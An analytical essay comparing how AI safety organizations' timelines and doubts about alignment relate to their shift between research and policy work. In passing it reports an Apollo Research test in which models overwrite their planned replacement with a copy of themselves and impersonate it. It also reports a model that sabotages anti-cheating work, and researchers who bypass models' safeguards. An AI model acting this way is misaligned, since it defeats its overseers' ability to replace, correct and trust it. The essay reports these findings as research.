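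Then some of MIRI's staff were surprised by how impressive ChatGPT and GPT-4 were and by how seriously the public took warnings of extinction. Bourgon cited an article by Yudkowsky that was TIME's most-read page for a week, a Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their p(doom), and CAIS's one-sentence extinction statement. CAIS had therefore helped create the political opening that changed MIRI's mind. Even MIRI, one of the most pessimistic organizations in the field, had doubted its own research for more than two years before it turned to governments.

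Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. In the model's terms, *a* and *g* were both tiny, and only their ratio mattered. So a move into politics doesn't show that someone expects politics to work.

### The same demand for different reasons

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. Hendrycks asked for almost the same thing in November 2026, but they have very different plans for the pause. Hendrycks wants companies to use it to make their existing models more reliable and secure. Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They would rather find ways to enhance human intelligence, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to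 the smarter people who result.

CAIS has never said anything comparable, and in June 2026 it still saw "reason for hope". It might be keeping a more pessimistic view to itself, perhaps to avoid alarming donors who pay for research, but MIRI's experience suggests that an organization can state such a view openly and survive.

During its late-2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) admitted that it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work. The fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, but returning donors still provided 62% of the money raised, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz also funds Good Ventures, which made the two large gifts to CAIS in 2023. At least one of CAIS's main backers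 is evidently willing to fund an organization that has lost hope in alignment research.

MIRI's spending also followed a different pattern from CAIS's. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its budget stayed roughly level while its activity changed, so the new work replaced the old. CAIS grew, and added political work while continuing its research.

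For 2026, MIRI planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, with much of the research on questions such as how inspectors could verify a halt. MIRI still supports "a small amount" of technical alignment research.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change and added a dissent to the strategy update. They shared MIRI's concern about AI risk but preferred research, mostly because they thought it was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Over the next one to three years, they expected more from persuading academics and decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation, and they wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards.

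MIRI's leaders have since become blunter. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its leaders now look for progress in public attention. In their September 2026 review of the year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted that a congressman had held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares told a podcast in October that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, though he didn't think this was inevitable. With an unlimited budget, Soares said, he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

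### A shorter timeline and a research job

Paul Christiano has shorter timelines than MIRI's researchers did in 2023, but he still heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He has also led alignment research at OpenAI and AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

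Patel (2026) published *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Christiano, two days before Hendrycks called for a pause. Christiano thought there was about a one in three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if developers didn't slow down. He also thought such a system could overthrow the government. If the chance stayed at a third every year, his median forecast for superintelligence would be 1.7 years away. Under the decision rule, a researcher who agreed with him should then stay in slow research only if it seemed at least 5.1 times as effective as state work.

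He was also doubtful about alignment. According to Patel, he thinks that fixing known ways of cheating and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Those odds could mean that the best approach has a 45% chance of working or a 2% chance. If three independent approaches each had a 30% chance, there would be a 66% chance that at least one worked. Real approaches are likely to fail for some of the same reasons, so the combined chance would be lower.

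Christiano's estimates suggest that he is far from hopeless. He told Patel that the chance of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing that 10% by his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year gives a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. The real figure should be higher, because only the 10% allows for some slowing down. In a lecture in Toronto the week before, he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" of a takeover, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares, by comparison, think superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

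When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By mid-November his one-year figure had more than doubled. At the lecture he called the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

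Part of the reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced several hundred mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also pointed to a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup.

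Christiano's picture of the danger seems to have changed much less than his timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that, timing aside, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. If so, his case comes fairly close to isolating the effect of shorter timelines. Christiano responded by asking AI companies for a pause and didn't take up lobbying.

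Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months and perhaps six to 12. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He acknowledges that few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one. Unlike Hendrycks's limit on the largest training runs, which would let a company keep improving its algorithms, Christiano's pause would let it train a bigger model with the methods it already has.

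Wilkins thought that taking a seat on the board undermined Christiano's warnings, and asked why anyone who believed them wouldn't be "ripping the wires out of the walls". But someone who expects OpenAI to continue with or without him can reasonably want to be on its safety committee. Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. Hendrycks gave up advising AI companies ten weeks later, but neither man's decision is enough to show which of them is more afraid.

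### Other groups that kept doing research

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, studies the risks of powerful AI and techniques for reducing them. In August 2026 its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, thought AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence in 2032 or 2033, according to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at 35–40%. In 2025 he had given automated AI research an even chance within eight years, or by about 2033. His expected date seems to have moved two or three years closer, yet he has stayed in research. The two forecasts may not be directly comparable, because the 2026 dates may not represent an even chance.

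In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt explained his choice of problems by saying he thought the safety community had concentrated too much on optimistic scenarios and should work on desperate ones, "because that's where a lot of the risk lives". Hendrycks also expects companies to cut corners, but he concluded that governments must force them to behave better. Greenblatt's argument favors research that would be useful even if they behaved badly.

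FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, began in 2022, the same year as CAIS. In *AI in 2025*, its chief executive, Adam Gleave (2025), declined to choose between the view that human-level AI is near and the view that the evidence for this is mostly hype. He thought better tests might settle the matter. He acknowledged that nobody had a method that could reliably prevent unsafe outputs, and that his team had needed only a week or two to find ways to bypass the safeguards of two leading models every time. He nevertheless saw "tractable research directions" for dealing with deception.

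Gleave continues with research because he hopes to make some use of competition, which Hendrycks treats mainly as an obstacle to safety. Gleave argued that many customers would prefer a slightly less capable model that didn't lie about finishing its tasks, but they can't see how models compare on honesty. Researchers who published such comparisons could give companies a commercial motive to improve, and CAIS's MASK test could do the same.

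FAR.AI has also worked on policy. In June 2025 it brought more than 150 researchers, policymakers and other experts to Washington to discuss chip export controls, location checks and other ways of governing AI through hardware. Speakers there warned that the window for setting up effective rules would close in 1,000 days, in February 2028. Six months later, Gleave still treated the date of AGI as an open question. An organization can evidently add state strategy to its research without committing to short timelines, as CAIS did in 2023.

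Apollo Research tests models for deception. In an experiment that Gleave described, its researchers told models to achieve a goal "no matter what". Some models worked out that a planned replacement would stand in the way, overwrote the new model with a copy of themselves, and then pretended to be the replacement. The experiment shows what Apollo's researchers worry about, but not when they expect dangerous AI or how likely they think alignment is to be solved, so Apollo adds little to a comparison of beliefs on those two questions.

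Anthropic's interpretability team is harder to reconcile with the idea that short timelines drive people out of slow research. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei put an "MRI for AI" five to ten years away, but he also wrote that AI equivalent to a whole country of geniuses could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The MRI might arrive three to nine years too late. Amodei took this as a reason to put more effort into interpretability, because he saw the field as in a race with the models' intelligence. He also runs a company that sells those models, so he had a commercial reason to prefer faster research to slower AI.

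### The comparison in one table

| Organization | Main work | Timeline | Prospects for alignment | Stated reason for its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Technical research, with lobbying by the Action Fund since 2023 | 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 (Khoja, October 2025) | Problems unsolved, but "reason for hope" (June 2026) | Companies blocked narrower rules for years (Hendrycks, November 2026) |
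| MIRI | Communications and governance since 2023 | Median of 9 years to AGI (staff poll, fall 2023); better than even odds that humanity has less than a decade (Soares, October 2026) | Very unlikely to succeed in time (January 2024) | Less hope in research and more in governments (January 2024) |
| ARC | Theoretical alignment research | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown (Christiano, November 2026) | No current approach above even odds (November 2026) | On joining OpenAI's board: OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk (September 2026) |
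| Redwood Research | Technical research | AI research perhaps automated by 2030–31, superintelligence by 2032–33 (Greenblatt, August 2026) | 35–40% chance of AI takeover by 2040 (August 2026) | Much of the risk is in pessimistic scenarios (2025) |
| FAR.AI | Technical research, with some policy events | "Near" and "hype" both plausible (Gleave, December 2025) | No reliable method, but tractable directions (December 2025) | Research can make competition favor safer models (December 2025) |
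| Apollo Research | Tests for deception | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Explaining how models work inside | Very powerful AI as soon as 2026 or 2027 (Amodei, April 2025) | "MRI for AI" hoped for in 5–10 years (April 2025) | Understanding has to keep up with the models (April 2025) |

*The takeover figure for Redwood also reflects politics and timing, so it is only a rough guide to Greenblatt's view of alignment.*

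Timelines alone do not explain which organizations left research. If they did, the organizations with the highest thresholds would have left first. At the time of each forecast, the threshold was 1.36 for MIRI's poll, about 1.9 for Greenblatt's date for automated research (if it is his median), 2.4 for Khoja and 5.1 for Christiano. MIRI therefore had the weakest timeline-based reason of the four to leave, yet it left most completely. Adjusting for the different events being forecast makes the mismatch worse, because Christiano was forecasting superintelligence, which is harder to build than the AGI in Khoja's forecast.

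Doubt about alignment fits the pattern better, but only when it is extreme. Christiano, Greenblatt and Gleave all think current methods are inadequate, and all three work for research organizations. MIRI's leaders were much more doubtful and thought the field was mostly working on the wrong problems. CAIS also kept doing research, and its published doubts are closer to Gleave's than to MIRI's. Neither short timelines nor ordinary doubt about alignment explains by itself why CAIS took up lobbying when Redwood didn't.

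### Skills and access

MIRI's leaders already considered their main research program a failure, so MIRI gave up less by leaving research than CAIS would have. CAIS's researchers were producing widely used tests, and its computing cluster was supporting other people's work. This helps explain why MIRI replaced its research with political work while CAIS added political work to its research.

Some people have access to AI companies and can influence them without going through governments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR could estimate the speed of Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, although Anthropic redacted part of the report. Christiano can question OpenAI's managers as a member of their safety committee. Hendrycks also had access, as an adviser to several companies, but advisers can't vote. Because companies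 can ignore their advice, advisers have more reason to want a law than people with a formal role in overseeing the companies.

This explanation is only partly satisfying, because Christiano also wants domestic and international coordination. He wrote in September that companies could prepare for it by being open about their evidence and agreeing on safety standards. His work inside OpenAI may therefore support the sort of regulation Hendrycks is seeking from outside.

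### Whether AI will do the alignment research

A more important difference is who will do the alignment research at the end. Patel says the hope is that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, took Christiano to be describing the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan, and a poor one. Christiano expects things to end badly unless the AIs find something clever that people have missed.

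Even a modest hope of this kind raises the value of research today. If AI systems save a quarter of the value of unfinished research, as in the earlier example, the threshold for someone with Christiano's timeline falls from 5.1 to 1.4. Theoretical research then becomes a reasonable choice again for someone who expects superintelligence very soon. People who want to help the AIs do this work would also need to be near the companies when it begins.

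Gleave described an experiment that makes the hope look riskier. Anthropic researchers found that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks later sabotaged work meant to make cheating harder. He warned that people might be able to trust such agents to make AI more capable, because benchmarks can measure success, but not to work on alignment, where success is harder to measure. Automation could then widen the gap between capabilities and alignment.

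Hendrycks expects people to lose control of a full-speed intelligence recursion by default, so he has little reason to rely on AIs to solve alignment during one. He and Christiano can agree about dates and today's methods and still disagree about whether work done now will be useful to the next AIs. That disagreement would affect their choices more than a one- or two-year difference in their forecasts. Christiano isn't confident in the plan to rely on AIs either, which may be why he wants a pause as well.

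### Different jobs in the same campaign

Some of these groups may have divided the work. MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood and other groups, and Bourgon wrote that MIRI often sends researchers to apply for jobs at Redwood. MIRI would be unlikely to do that if it thought all technical research was a waste of time. Its departure from research was at least partly a judgment about what MIRI itself should do, and the same may be true of CAIS's move toward politics.

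*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes two plans that such a division could serve. Under Plan A, campaigners win a global pause, ideally for decades, while researchers work on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence. If the campaigners fail, Plan C is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to stop together just short of superintelligence, for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts. They would spend those months working on alignment with the help of very advanced AI, then release their system before the rivals caught up.

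Plan A needs people to raise public concern, educate politicians and develop ways to verify a treaty, as MIRI and CAIS both do. Plan C needs good alignment teams inside the leading companies. Under Plan C, a company with a six-month lead would need methods ready to test, so the research at Redwood or ARC could be valuable even if it were unfinished. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could therefore join either effort.

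Alexander wrote that until about 2023, people in AI safety thought a global pause was so unlikely that they should mainly prepare for Plan C, and that they put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT got the general public's attention. MIRI changed its strategy and the CAIS Action Fund formed in the same year, though MIRI was much more pessimistic about alignment than CAIS. A political opening would explain why two organizations with different beliefs changed course at the same time. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also a technical surprise, so both could have acted because their timelines had shortened.

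In November 2026, Christiano asked for a pause because of technical progress. Hendrycks asked for one two days later, but his public argument was about companies and voters. Christiano's reasons show that surprising AI progress was enough to lead one well-informed person to ask for a pause.

### Survivors and small numbers

The comparison overrepresents optimists about research, because a research group whose leaders lose all hope in research will close or do something else, and so won't be on a list of research groups in 2026. Gleave, for example, runs an organization that recruits people to alignment work, and he called some alignment problems tractable while addressing an alignment workshop. People may also come to believe in whatever they are good at. Every surviving research group sees some promise in research, but this is weak evidence that people with CAIS's doubts usually stay in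 research.

The seven organizations in the table are also too few to separate the possible causes. Four yes-or-no differences, such as whether a group has technical skill, access to companies, hope in AI researchers and political contacts, can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The organizations aren't independent either, since they share donors and staff and react to each other. For example, MIRI's change of strategy was partly a response to CAIS's statement.

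Most rows also use one person's forecast to represent a whole organization, and podcasts tend to invite people with striking forecasts. Only the MIRI figure comes from a poll of colleagues. Most of them gave forecasts under ten years, but one gave 52, which suggests that a single spokesperson's forecast can conceal wide disagreement within an organization.

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems, because their skills and employers change more slowly than their forecasts. Greenblatt's expected date moved closer between 2025 and 2026, and he continued doing technical research. Christiano's estimate of the risk more than doubled in ten weeks, and he called for a pause while remaining head of ARC and on OpenAI's board. Shorter timelines led Christiano to ask more of AI companies, but neither man became a lobbyist.
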